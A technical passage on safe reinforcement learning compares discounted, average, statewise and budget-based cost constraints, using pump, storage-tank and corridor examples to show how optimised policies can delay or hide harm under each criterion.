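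In each round, ACPO runs the current policy and estimates its average reward and cost. It also estimates how much better or worse than average each action is in each state. It then looks for the policy change that most improves the predicted reward while keeping the predicted average cost within the limit l and the new policy close to the old one. If no such change exists, a recovery step moves the policy mainly in the direction that lowers cost and partly in one that lowers reward. CPO's recovery step uses only the cost-lowering direction. Finally, ACPO shortens the step until the estimated constraints hold. The theory still allows the new policy to exceed the cost limit, by an amount that grows with the step size and with how far the current policy exceeds the limit.

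### Experiments with robots and traffic

Agnihotri and colleagues tested ACPO on four kinds of simulated task. In Gather, a robot earns reward for gathering green balls and incurs a cost for red ones. In Circle, it earns reward for moving in a circle and incurs a cost if the circle is too wide. In Grid, the system controls the traffic lights of a three-by-three road network and must keep traffic flowing without leaving a light red for more than 5 seconds in a row. In Bottleneck, the system steers some of the vehicles at a merge and must keep the others from travelling slowly for more than 10 seconds. The paper marks the limits on average cost as dashed lines on its graphs but doesn't give their values.

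Three of the five comparison methods, CPO, its close variant PCPO and the general-purpose PPO, used discounted sums with γ = 0.999. The other two were ATRPO, which maximises average reward, and BVF-PPO, which converts a limit on total cost into limits for individual states. PPO and ATRPO have no built-in constraints, so the researchers added the cost as a penalty with a hand-picked weight. They trained each method for 100,000 steps, five times per task. After every 1,000 steps of training, they measured average reward and cost over ten runs of 1,000 steps each.

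In Gather with a point-shaped robot, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's and 36.1% higher than PCPO's, with no more constraint violation. With an ant-like robot, its reward was 41.1% and 61.5% higher, respectively, and it satisfied the constraint. ACPO violated its limits more often in Grid and Bottleneck, but the researchers still rate it above every other method there.

These results are weak evidence about the criterion itself, because the algorithms differ in other ways, including how they estimate the value of an action and how they recover from a violation. ATRPO also optimises an average, yet it and PPO earned the lowest rewards in four of the tasks and broke the limits. In three of those tasks, no penalty weight satisfied the constraint. An average criterion is therefore not enough for good results, and ACPO's handling of constraints may explain much of its advantage.

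The experiments also do not test the claim about long-term safety. The reported percentages compare rewards, and each evaluation lasted 1,000 steps, which is one effective horizon at γ = 0.999. With a permitted rate of 10%, a quiet-start policy would not start causing harm until step 2,302, so it would pass every evaluation. A direct test would train one algorithm under both criteria, on a task where harm can be postponed, and compare early and late costs over much longer runs.

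### How the two measures are linked

For a fixed policy, (1−γ) times the discounted cost tends to the average cost as γ tends to 1. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, obtain the limit from an expansion by the mathematician David Blackwell, which for costs reads

discounted cost = average cost/(1−γ) + bias + a remainder that tends to 0

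The bias is the expected total after subtracting the average cost from each step's cost. Multiplying every term by 1−γ leaves only the average cost as γ approaches 1. The result applies to models with finitely many states and actions, bounded costs, and a policy that depends only on the current state. Dewanto and Gallagher also assume that under each policy the system settles into a single group of states, which it keeps revisiting at irregular intervals. The average cost is then the same from every starting state.

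For the pump that never flushes, the average cost is 1, while (1−γ) times the discounted cost is 0.664 at γ = 0.99, 0.952 at 0.999 and 0.995 at 0.9999. The bias is −50 because the filter stays clear for an average of 50 steps before spilling starts.

A bound on discounted cost does not bound average cost, even when γ is very close to 1, because the policy can change with γ. If the quiet period T is fixed, the scaled discounted cost is Cγ^T, which approaches C as γ approaches 1. But an optimiser can choose T after the designer has chosen γ. With C = 1 and a permitted rate of 10%, it can wait 230 steps at γ = 0.99 or 23,025 steps at γ = 0.9999. In both cases the scaled discounted cost is just under 0.1 and the average cost is 1.

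Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, describe another link, which is exact for every γ. The long-run average cost equals 1−γ times the mean discounted cost of the states, with each state weighted by the long-run share of time the system spends in it. The careful pump spends 50 of every 51 steps with a clear filter, where its discounted cost at γ = 0.99 is 0.971, and the other step with a clogged filter, where it is 1.461. The weighted mean is 0.980, and multiplying it by 0.01 gives the average cost of 0.0098. The quiet start therefore depends on measuring the discounted cost only from step 0, since the states the policy occupies later all have a high discounted cost.

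Outside finite models, the average may not settle. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, gives examples in which a system alternates between two levels of reward for longer and longer periods. Suppose a system does one unit of harm per step for 1 step, none for 10 steps, one per step for 100, none for 1,000, and so on. Its running average keeps swinging between about 0.09 and 0.91 units per step. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, follow the standard convention for rewards and take the lower value. The lower value is cautious for a reward, but a safety specification should use the upper value for a cost, because the lower one would give this system a score of only 0.09.

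### A burst with an average cost of zero

A limit on long-run average cost does not restrict harm whose total is finite. If the tank bursts once and releases 1,000 units, the average cost over N steps is 1,000/N, which tends to zero as N grows. The same is true of a burst of a billion units, at any step. A discounted bound rules out a large burst in the near future, but an average bound allows one even at step 0.

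Harm can add up to an infinite total and still average zero per step in the long run if it becomes rare enough. Suppose a tank bursts at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, releasing 1,000 units each time. After a million steps, it has burst 20 times, and the average is 0.02 units per step. After a billion steps, it has burst 30 times, and the average is 0.00003 units.

Dewanto and Gallagher acknowledge this weakness in terms of rewards. An average leaves out rewards from transient states, which the system eventually stops visiting, so policies with very different early rewards can tie. They describe Arthur Veinott's family of stricter criteria, which break such ties by comparing the bias and then further terms of the expansion. This would help with the tank, because a pump that fills it once and otherwise flushes at every clog has the same average cost as the careful pump but a bias 1,000 units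 higher, whether the burst comes at step 10 or step 10,000. A designer could limit the bias along with the average, although ACPO limits only the average.

### Harm that nobody can undo

ACPO's theory relies on what Agnihotri and colleagues call the standard assumption that, under every policy, the system can get from any state to any other. This guarantees that the long-run average exists and does not depend on the starting state, but it also rules out permanent damage. Even the pump does not satisfy the assumption, because under "never flush" a clogged filter never clears. Hutter objects that the real world does not satisfy it either, since someone who loses an arm does not get it back.

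A limit on long-run average cost does not constrain a harm that is counted only once. If contaminating groundwater has a cost of 1 at the step when it happens and 0 afterwards, the average cost is zero, even for a policy that contaminates the groundwater immediately. The designer can instead assign a cost of 1 to every step from the contamination onwards. The average cost of a run is then 1 if contamination ever occurs and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that contamination ever occurs. Limiting this expected value to 0.05 limits that probability to 5%, however late the contamination would occur.

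However, this model needs a state the system never leaves, which ACPO's assumption rules out. The same policy may also lead to contamination in some runs and not in others, so the average depends on chance events and on the starting state. Dewanto and Gallagher call a learning method that can handle such differing averages the "ultimate goal" of this line of work. Exact calculation can handle these averages in a small known model, but a learner that estimates average cost from runs of 1,000 steps would learn nothing about contamination at step 5,000.

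Tasks that end raise a similar problem, since their average cost over an endless run is zero under every policy. Dewanto and Gallagher add a reset that returns the system to the start, so that the average covers repeated attempts. In their experiments on two such tasks, learning with this average reached the same performance as learning with undiscounted totals, but faster. The method suits a game that restarts from the same position, but it would misrepresent a series of pumps beside one river, because replacing a pump does not clean the groundwater.

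### Postponing for ever

Hutter gives an example of what can go wrong when an agent stops discounting. In each cycle the agent can wait or act. It is rewarded only the first time it acts, and acting first in cycle k earns (k−1)/k, which is 0.5 in cycle 2 and 0.99 in cycle 100. An agent that lives for m cycles and maximises its total reward therefore waits until the last one. As m grows, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never acts and receives nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

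With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent acts in cycle 10 or 11, which are equally good. Looking a fixed number of cycles ahead works less well. An agent that always plans for the current cycle and the next one prefers to wait now and act in the next. It makes the same comparison every cycle, so it never acts.

The long-run average does not help here, because a single reward of any size averages to zero, so all policies tie. In the earlier repair example, the repair costs 150, each step without it costs 1, and discounting at 0.99 postpones the repair forever. Never repairing has an average cost of 1, while repairing at any time has an average cost of 0, because a finite total cost also averages to zero. Minimizing the average therefore requires the repair but sets no deadline, so a policy may wait a million steps and do a million units of harm first.

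### Whether to discount a task without end

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is the wrong formulation for tasks that never end, such as routing internet traffic or controlling the temperature of a data centre. Their main argument concerns policies represented by a neural network or other compact formula. An optimal discounted policy is usually defined as one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists if any rule is allowed, but a network of limited size often cannot represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, in which case none is optimal. They therefore say that discounted reinforcement learning is not an optimisation problem.

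That argument does not apply to a bound on discounted cost measured from step 0, because that cost is a single number for each policy. Naik and colleagues also consider this way of scoring policies, and object that it gives too much weight to the early part of the system's life. The system may never return to its starting state, and the states it meets later may be quite different. This second objection applies directly to a safety specification, and the quiet start is an example.

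They also show that discounting can change which behaviour looks best. In one example, a system repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 that takes five steps to arrive. Suppose each choice takes five steps, with the reward of 1 arriving on the first step and the reward of 2 on the last. The average reward per step is then 0.2 for the first option and 0.4 for the second, but a discounting system prefers the first when γ is below about 0.84, because 2γ⁴ is then less than 1. They reject raising γ as a solution because the value needed depends on dynamics the designer usually does not know, and because many learning algorithms become unstable when γ is near 1.

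Dewanto and Gallagher reach a similar conclusion but see more use for discounting. They accept it where it describes something real, such as a chance of shutdown that does not depend on the system's actions. Otherwise they treat γ as part of the solution method. It has practical advantages there: discounted algorithms converge without any assumption about which states the system revisits, and a smaller γ makes estimates less noisy. In their grid-navigation experiment, values of γ below about 0.83 led to worse policies, while larger values slowed learning. They ask whether it is ethical to run a policy forever when it is suboptimal only because someone chose the wrong criterion.

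Both papers make a good case for long-run averages when the aim is to collect reward indefinitely, since a poor start hardly matters over an endless run. But early harm can matter more than everything that follows. Dewanto and Gallagher recommend the average most strongly for systems that revisit every state, where no damage is permanent.

Kazemi and colleagues face the same restriction when they translate temporal logic specifications into average rewards. Their method learns from a single endless run without resets, and they report that it found optimal policies where earlier methods based on discounting failed. It requires that from every state some policy can reach every other state, though an extension also allows states that the system eventually leaves whatever the policy. The method accepts only absolute liveness specifications, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate. "Flush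 the filter again and again" qualifies, but "the tank never bursts" does not, because a single burst violates it permanently. Any specification that a system can satisfy becomes acceptable if "eventually" is put in front of it. The tank specification then requires only that the tank never bursts after some point, so a pump that bursts it once on the first day and never again satisfies the specification.

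## Checking the bound from every state reached

The second proposed repair keeps the discount but restarts it at every step. The expected discounted cost from each state the policy can reach must be at most d. Gan and Mandal's limit, which would rule out the tank, is a statewise bound of this kind.

### From one step to a thousand

Let V_t be the expected discounted cost from step t onwards, given the state at step t. It is the expected cost of the current step plus γ times the expected value at the next one:

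V_t = E[c_t] + γE[V_(t+1)]

The statewise bound keeps V_t at or below d. Costs are never negative, so E[c_t] cannot exceed V_t, and no step can have an expected cost above d, however late it comes. With d = 10, a burst that is certain to happen and has a cost of 1,000 units breaks the bound at step 1. At step 0 the burst is 459 steps away and its discounted cost is 9.92. One step later its discounted cost is 10.02, which is over the budget. A verifier with a model of the tank can find this violation before the system runs.

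The same equation limits the total. Rearranged, it gives the expected cost of step t as E[V_t] − γE[V_(t+1)]. In the sum over steps 0 to N−1, each value from V_1 to V_(N−1) appears once with weight 1 and once with weight −γ, so

E[c_0 + … + c_(N−1)] = V_0 + (1−γ)E[V_1 + … + V_(N−1)] − γE[V_N]

The last term can only lower the total, and every other V is at most d. The expected total over N steps is therefore at most

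d(1 + (1−γ)(N−1))

With d = 10, γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, this comes to 109.9. A designer who derived the budget from a permitted rate of 10% intended at most 100 units of harm. A system can reach 109.9 by doing 0.1 units of harm at each of the first 999 steps, 10 units at the last step and none afterwards.

The table applies the bound to four policies, with d = 10 and γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Discounted cost from step 0 | Highest discounted cost from a later state | Expected total in 1,000 steps |
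|---|---|---|---|
| One burst of 1,000 units at step 459 | 9.92 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One unit at every step from step 230 | 9.91 | 100 | 770 |
| 10% chance of one unit at every step | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 units at every step | 10 | 10 | 100 |

All four policies meet the bound from step 0, but only the last two meet it from every state. Checking every state rules out policies that meet the bound only by delaying harm, but it still allows policies that cause large harm with low probability. The last policy, for example, has a 9.5% chance of causing at least one release of 1,000 units within 1,000 steps.

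Over a long run, the total cost that the statewise bound permits grows by (1−γ)d per step. The bound therefore also limits the long-run average cost, to 0.1 per step in this example. Unlike a plain limit on the average, it rules out a large burst of cost that is certain to happen. The undiscounted total can still grow without limit, and after a million steps the bound allows about 100,000 units.

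A budget that works from step 0 may be too small for later states. The pump that flushes its filter at every clog has a discounted cost of 0.97 from a clear filter but 1.46 from a clogged one, so it exceeds a statewise budget of 1. It meets a budget of 1.47. At one step a minute, the formula then limits the expected spill to about 7,730 units in a year, one and a half times what this pump spills.

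### A separate price for each state

Many methods for constrained learning multiply the amount by which cost exceeds the budget by a number called a Lagrange multiplier, then subtract the result from the reward. They raise the multiplier while the policy is over budget. With a single multiplier, training controls the average cost over all starting states, so low cost from some states can offset high cost from others.

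*Feasible Actor-Critic* trains a neural network that gives each state its own multiplier. A second network estimates the discounted cost from each state, and a third chooses actions. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the multipliers. The policy update increases reward minus the multiplier times the estimated cost, and the multiplier update raises the multiplier in states where the estimated cost exceeds d and lowers it where the cost is below d. The paper's formal constraint covers only starting states, but the algorithm trains on states drawn from stored past experience, including states from the middle of a run.

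In some states no policy can satisfy the bound. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from a speed of 10 metres per second, so if it is 8 metres from an obstacle at that speed, it will crash whatever it does. The paper calls such states infeasible. In theory their multipliers grow without limit, until cost outweighs reward completely and the policy becomes the safest one possible. In practice the researchers treat any multiplier above a threshold, 2 in their navigation tasks, as infinite. In one test run, moving blocks surrounded a robot and its multiplier rose above 2, so the robot turned round and waited. Once the blocks had passed, the multiplier fell and the robot steered around the remaining obstacles to its goal.

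The researchers tested the method on three simulated walking robots with a speed limit of 1.5. The robots' average speeds under the method were between 1.30 and 1.48, and it earned more reward than all three comparison methods on every robot. In the two navigation tasks, it had far fewer dangerous episodes than the others. Its average rates of dangerous steps in those tasks were 6.4% and 6.1%, against a limit of 10%, while the other methods had rates between 9.8% and 16.7%. One of the other methods, which controlled only the average, left about half of the states in a training batch with a discounted cost above 10.

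This safety reduced the reward. In both navigation tasks, the method earned less than every alternative, by 9% to 60%. The paper proves that, under strong assumptions about convexity, statewise constraints allow at least as much reward as a constraint on the average. But it also proves that, if every starting state is feasible, any policy that meets the statewise constraint also meets the average one. The statewise constraint then leaves fewer policies to choose from and cannot raise the best achievable reward, so both theorems can apply only where the best reward is the same under either constraint. The navigation results fit the second theorem better.

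Because of how the method treats infeasible states, its constraint does not exclude filling the storage tank. Once the waste is in the tank and the burst is 458 steps away or less, no action can bring the discounted cost below 10, so those states are infeasible and the formal constraint does not apply to them. Their multipliers may grow very large, but by then there is nothing for the policy to change. At step 0, when the system decides whether to fill the tank, the estimated cost is only 9.92, so nothing pushes the multiplier up. The constraint does exclude the quiet start, because a system that is about to do harm at every step can still choose not to.

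### Keeping compliance possible

Control engineers know this problem from model predictive control, in which a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two properties of a state. A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the planning constraint now, and endlessly feasible if such a policy will still exist at every later step. If the tank lasts 1,000 steps, the state just after filling it has a discounted cost of 0.04, so it is initially feasible under a budget of 10. It is not endlessly feasible, because 542 steps later the burst is 458 steps away and no policy can meet the budget.

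The main example is a car that has to brake for an obstacle. With a planning horizon of five steps and no condition on where the plan ends, the controller at first finds plans that satisfy the constraint. By step 4 it is braking as hard as it can, but the violation is already unavoidable. A long enough horizon prevents this. A learned policy can fail in the same way if training stops too early. After 50 rounds of training, the policy met its planning constraint at step 0 but not at step 1, and violated the real constraint some steps later. After 10,000 rounds, it remained safe throughout.

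Yang and colleagues describe two general remedies. The designer can restrict the system to a control invariant set, a set of states where some action always keeps the system inside the set, or combine all future constraints into a single function, as the safety value in reachability analysis does. Their theory covers deterministic systems with constraints on individual states, but the first remedy also works for a discounted budget.

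For a small known model, a verifier can compute such a set by elimination. It finds the lowest discounted cost achievable from each state and deletes the states where this exceeds d. It also deletes every action that might lead to a deleted state, and every state left without an action. Then it recomputes the costs and repeats until nothing changes. In the corridor, the first round deletes every state from which the burst is at most 458 steps away. The state before those leads only to a deleted state, so the verifier deletes it next, and the deletions continue back to the action that fills the tank. The result is the same for a tank that lasts a million steps. If any starting state remains, the lowest-cost policy on the remaining states and actions meets the bound from every state it reaches.

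In the earlier case where the reward has a larger discount factor than the cost, the best plan at step 0 puts off all dangerous steps until about step 230. If the system replans at step 1 with a full budget of 10, it again puts them off by about 230 steps, and if it replans this way at every step, it never takes one. Replanning alone does not prevent the harm in the tank example, because the system commits itself to the harm in the first step of the plan.

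### What the state has to record

The statewise bound applies to whatever the verifier counts as a state. A quiet-start policy behaves differently at steps 0 and 230 even if the filter is clear at both, so the state has to include the policy's clock or memory as well as the machine's condition. If the verifier treats the two steps as one state, no single cost is correct for that state.

Some facts are hidden from the system, which can only assign probabilities to them. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a rover that must choose between two tunnels. Tunnel A brings more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certainly clear. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover has a sensor that is right 80% of the time. The expected cost of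 tunnel A rises to 8 if the sensor reports rocks and falls to 2 if it reports none. These average 5, so under a limit that applies only at the start, the best policy enters tunnel A even when the sensor reports rocks. The paper calls this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". If the limit also applied after the sensor's report, the rover would have to take tunnel B when the sensor reported rocks.

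Even then, the limit depends on what the pump can observe. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that an earlier operator filled the tank, and the pump cannot tell. If a burst counts as 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is at most 5, which is within a budget of 10 until the step at which the tank would burst. The expected harm can exceed the budget before then only if something observable changes.

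### Carrying the remaining budget

Another approach is to record in the state how much of the budget the system has used. Whether this stops deferred harm depends on whether the stored budget grows while the system waits.

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* keeps a running total of past costs. Its main constraint requires that, with probability 1, this total never exceed the budget during a run of fixed length. Because costs are not discounted, a budget of 10 rules out a burst of 1,000 no matter when in the run it would occur, and if each step can cost at most 1, the system can do maximum harm on no more than ten steps. The paper proves that policies which ignore past costs can do arbitrarily badly under such a constraint, since they must either act too cautiously or risk exceeding the budget. Once the total is part of the state, ordinary planning and learning methods apply.

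Checking only that the next cost fits the remaining budget is not enough. Filling the tank costs nothing at the time, and afterwards the system cannot avoid exceeding its budget. The paper proves that such dead ends cannot occur if a zero-cost action is always available, but the corridor has none at its last state. Planning backwards from the last step finds these dead ends but not harm beyond that step. In a run of 1,000 steps, a system that fills the tank at step 600 would finish within budget, and the tank would burst at step 1,059. The paper's extension to endless runs discounts the costs, so the system can again benefit from delaying harm.

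The requirement of probability 1 is also very strict for systems with ordinary accidents. A pump that runs whenever its filter is clear and flushes whenever it clogs spills about 9.8 units on average in 1,000 steps. In the worst run, the filter clogs after every flush and the pump spills 250 units. The budget would have to be 250 units to allow this policy, although the chance of such a run is practically zero. For the same reason, Ho and colleagues reject worst-case limits when the true state is uncertain.

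Exact solutions are slow to compute. The problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items that fit a weight limit. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within them is NP-hard, so an efficient general method probably doesn't exist. On test problems with one state and two actions, the exact method took about a minute for a run of 15 steps. An approximate method that could exceed the budget by 10% took about two seconds for 100 steps.

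Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, stores the remaining budget and replaces the ordinary cost of the task with a large penalty n at every step where that budget is negative. The theory uses the discounted budget described for the tank, which grows while the system waits. In all the experiments, however, the safety discount factor was 1, so the stored budget never grew, even when the system waited. The published results therefore test only the undiscounted budget. In the pendulum task, where the budget was 30, none of the Sauté policies exceeded it in testing, while the comparison methods sometimes did. In a harder navigation task, a few Sauté runs went over budget, and a few others earned much less reward.

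Delaying harm can still benefit the system because the penalty is discounted. The paper proves that an infinite penalty enforces the constraint with probability 1, but a learning algorithm needs a finite one, and the task's discount factor applies to it. In the double-pendulum task, the penalty n was 200. With a task discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 200 at every step from step 600 onwards has a present value of only 48. A system that saves 100 now by filling a tank that bursts 600 steps later would therefore gain overall, even though its stored budget is undiscounted. A larger n would remove this gain, but in the experiments values of 10,000 and above led to more runs with unusually high costs, which the paper attributes to numerical problems.

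Ho and colleagues check the bound at every history the system can reach, but their allowance also grows by 1/γ per step. They require the discounted expected cost so far plus the discounted expected cost still to come to stay within the original budget. For the tank, the allowance at step 458 is 998 and the discounted cost of the burst is 990, so the policy complies. The lottery at step 0 does not comply, because a system that has drawn the harmful action has already incurred a cost of 1,000. The statewise bound with a fixed d instead stops the tank but permits the lottery, whose expected cost before the draw is 10. A designer could exclude both policies by imposing both requirements.

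Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared the two kinds of stored budget, and their version with a discounted budget performed substantially worse than all the others. They suggest this is because the benchmark limits undiscounted cost, and because a discounted budget magnifies early costs as time passes, so the system has to learn to handle a much wider range of values. They acknowledge that they have no theory to justify the choice. Their method still discounts the future costs it predicts, so when the system fills the tank, a distant enough burst fits the remaining budget.

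## How the choice of γ and a cap on per-step cost change the worst case

A designer who checks the bound only from step 0, rather than from every state as the statewise bound requires, can still limit late harm by raising γ, lowering the cap C on per-step cost, or limiting how long the system runs. How well these measures work depends mainly on whether the length of the run is known in advance.

### Runs of known length

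Suppose the system runs for N steps, numbered 0 to N−1. The last step has the smallest weight, γ^(N−1), so every unit of harm uses at least that much of the budget. The expected total is therefore at most

d/γ^(N−1)

A policy reaches this limit by doing all its harm in the last step, if the cap allows it. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, the limit is about 229,000 units at γ = 0.99 but only 27 at γ = 0.999.

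If γ is at least 1 − 1/N, the effective horizon is at least as long as the run. The last step's weight is then at least (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which falls towards 1/e as N grows but always stays above it. The total is therefore less than e times the budget, or about 2.72d. If the effective horizon is ten times as long as the run, this bound falls to about 1.1d.

A cap of C = 1 lowers the worst total further, because the policy has to spread its harm over earlier steps, which have larger weights. The table gives the largest number of steps at maximum harm in a run of 1,000 steps, for three ways of setting the budget. The last two columns start from a permitted rate of 10%, or 100 units over the run.

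| γ | d fixed at 10 | d = 0.1/(1−γ) | d = 0.1 × (1−γ^1000)/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 770 | 770 (d = 10) | 770 (d = 10) |
| 0.999 | 26 | 240 (d = 100) | 158 (d = 63.2) |
| 0.9999 | 11 | 1,000 (d = 1,000) | 104 (d = 95.2) |

With the budget fixed at 10, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the worst total from 770 to 26. But the same budget then allows evenly spread harm at a rate of only 1.6%, so it may rule out policies the designer meant to permit. Keeping the permitted rate at 10% means raising the budget to 100. Each unit of late harm uses more of the budget than it did at γ = 0.99, but the budget is ten times as large, so the worst total rises to 240, still below 770.

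At γ = 0.9999 the rescaled budget is 1,000. Maximum harm at all 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of only 952, so the bound allows it. The formula d = rate/(1−γ) assumes that the run is much longer than the effective horizon, but here it is a tenth as long. The full formula from *Feasible Actor-Critic*, in the last column, corrects for this, and the worst total it allows approaches the intended 100 as γ approaches 1.

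For a run of known length, the designer can also drop the discount from the specification by setting γ = 1. The undiscounted total of a finite run is always finite, and the constraint then keeps it within the budget.

These limits hold only if the run ends on time. With γ = 0.999, d = 10 and C = 1, a system can do 26 units of harm if it stops after 1,000 steps, as the designer expected, but 5,401 if it runs for 10,000.

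### Unlimited runs and the role of the cap

In an unlimited run with any positive budget, no γ below 1 and no constant positive cap can bound the total cost, because a long enough finite delay always brings the quiet start within budget. The table shows the effect of the cap at γ = 0.99 and d = 10.

| Cap C | Steps before maximum harm | Total after 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 688 | 99,931,200 |
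| 10 | 459 | 9,995,410 |
| 1 | 230 | 999,770 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100,000 |

Over a long run, the total is almost exactly proportional to the cap. A lower cap also shortens the delay, because each harmful step uses less of the budget. Once C is at most (1−γ)d, the delay is zero and every policy satisfies the bound, because even maximum harm at every step has a discounted cost of at most d. Only the cap then limits harm. In the last row, it limits harm to 0.1 units at every step, which is stricter than a permitted average of 0.1. The pump could not meet this cap, because flushing its filter spills half a unit.

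The main benefit of a cap is that it limits the size of any single harm, however late it occurs. This matters most when the river can recover from many small spills but not from one large one.

The cap has to limit the harm itself, for example through a valve that restricts the flow. If a programmer only clips the recorded cost at 1, a burst of 1,000 units counts as 1 and stays within a budget of 10, even at step 0.

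A cap that shrinks over time can bound total harm. If the cap at step t is 0.999^t, the total can never exceed 1,000 units. But from step 693 the cap is below half a unit, so the pump could no longer flush a clogged filter.

### When γ is large enough for a known environment

For a known finite MDP, some γ below 1 is large enough that raising it further no longer changes which policies are optimal. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which the optimal policies are exactly the Blackwell-optimal ones. Any policy that is optimal for a γ above this value also has the best possible long-run average reward.

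Such a value exists because a finite MDP has only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state. The discounted value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and so is the difference between the values of any two policies. This difference is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ, so above some γ below 1 the ranking of the policies no longer changes.

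Below the Blackwell discount factor, a larger γ can make the chosen policy worse. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, a system chooses once among three options. Option X gives a reward of 1 immediately. Option Y gives nothing at first, then 6, then −8. Option Z gives nothing at first, then 8/3, then −16/9. Their discounted values are 1, 6γ − 8γ² and 8γ/3 − 16γ²/9. X is best for γ below 1/4, and Y is best between 1/4 and 1/2. Above 1/2, X is best again, except that Z ties with it at exactly 3/4, which is the Blackwell discount factor. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore lowers the undiscounted total of the chosen option from 1 to −2. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that in other examples the best choice can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises.

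They also prove an upper limit on the Blackwell discount factor that needs no assumptions about how the states connect. Let S be the number of states, m a common denominator for all probabilities and rewards, and r the largest numerator of any reward. The Blackwell discount factor is then below 1 − η, where

η = 1 / (2 K^(K/2+2) (L+1)^K), with K = 2S − 1 and L = 2S r m^(2S) 4^S

In the proof, the values of γ at which two policies tie are roots of a polynomial that also has a root at 1. A general theorem gives a minimum distance between distinct roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, so a tie cannot lie too close to 1.

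For the pump, S = 2, m = 50 and r = 50, so η ≈ 1.3 × 10^−33. A designer who relied on this limit would need an effective horizon of about 7.5 × 10^32 steps, or more than 10^27 years at one step a minute. The pump's actual Blackwell discount factor is 0, because when the filter clogs, flushing spills less than running and leaves the filter clear, so it is the better choice at every γ.

The limit is still useful in theory because linear programming can solve an MDP with such a γ in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although methods that repeatedly update estimates could take far too long. Grand-Clément and Petrik expect that a tighter limit is possible, since the theorem on roots applies to all polynomials, not just those that arise from MDPs. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, suggest that the structure of the environment,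 such as how strongly the choice of action affects the next state, might give a much tighter limit.

Even an exact Blackwell discount factor would not be enough to check whether a policy meets a budget. It identifies the policies with the best score, but any policy whose cost is at most d meets the budget, and most of these do not minimise cost. The proof that a Blackwell discount factor exists also relies on a finite list of policies that use neither a clock nor random choices. For the two-state pump, this list leaves out the quiet start, which needs a clock because it flushes a clogged filter at step 768 but not at step 769.

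Suppose the budget is a permitted rate divided by 1−γ. For each policy on the list, whether it meets the budget stops changing once γ is close enough to 1. The budget then gives the same result as limiting long-run average cost to the permitted rate, unless the average exactly equals that rate. However, giving the pump a clock that counts to T creates a larger MDP, where the threshold for γ is higher.

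### A corridor longer than the horizon

No single γ is large enough for every environment. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019, a work in progress) gives a simple example. A system can stay where it is and receive a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps along a corridor without reward and then receive 1 at every step. The discounted value of staying is ε/(1−γ), and that of walking is γ^H/(1−γ). Staying has the higher value whenever ε is greater than γ^H. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the system never leaves if the corridor has 459 steps or more. Raising γ to 0.999 only moves that limit to 4,603 steps.

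The storage tank example has the same structure, but with harm at the end. Suppose the optimiser weighs harm directly against reward, filling the tank saves 100 immediately, and the tank bursts after T steps, which counts as a loss of 1,000. Filling looks worthwhile whenever 1,000γ^T is less than 100. The Blackwell discount factor is 0.1^(1/T), which is about 0.977 for a tank that lasts 100 steps, 0.9977 for 1,000 steps and 0.99977 for 10,000. To make filling look not worthwhile, the effective horizon has to be at least about 43% of the tank's life, so the designer has to know how long the tank can last.

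A positive discounted budget has the same weakness, since a long enough corridor makes a burst of any fixed size comply.

Denis also points out that a γ just above the threshold may not help in practice. In his corridor with ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and H = 458, walking has a value of 1.002 and staying a value of 1. An algorithm that guarantees a value within 0.01 of the best could return either policy, although walking earns a hundred times as much reward in the long run.

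### Penalties and warning time

A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward when the system enters an unsafe state, instead of setting a budget. Discounting also shrinks a delayed penalty, so the penalty has to be large enough to affect the system's choice while the system can still avoid the harm.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) calculate how large the penalty P has to be for systems without randomness. They assume that once a violation is unavoidable, it follows within H steps. After a violation, the system stays in the unsafe state forever and loses P at every step.

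If each reward is between r_min and r_max, an unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps and then −P at every later step. A safe action leaves the system able to avoid violations forever and earn at least r_min at every step. Safe actions are certain to be better if

(r_max(1 − γ^H) − Pγ^H)/(1−γ) < r_min/(1−γ)

which gives

P > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

A loss of P at every step has a discounted value of P/(1−γ) at the moment of the violation. The table gives the smallest such value that satisfies the formula when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

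| Longest warning time H (steps) | Penalty at γ = 0.99 | Penalty at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 173 | 105 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 million | 1,720 |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^45 | 22 million |

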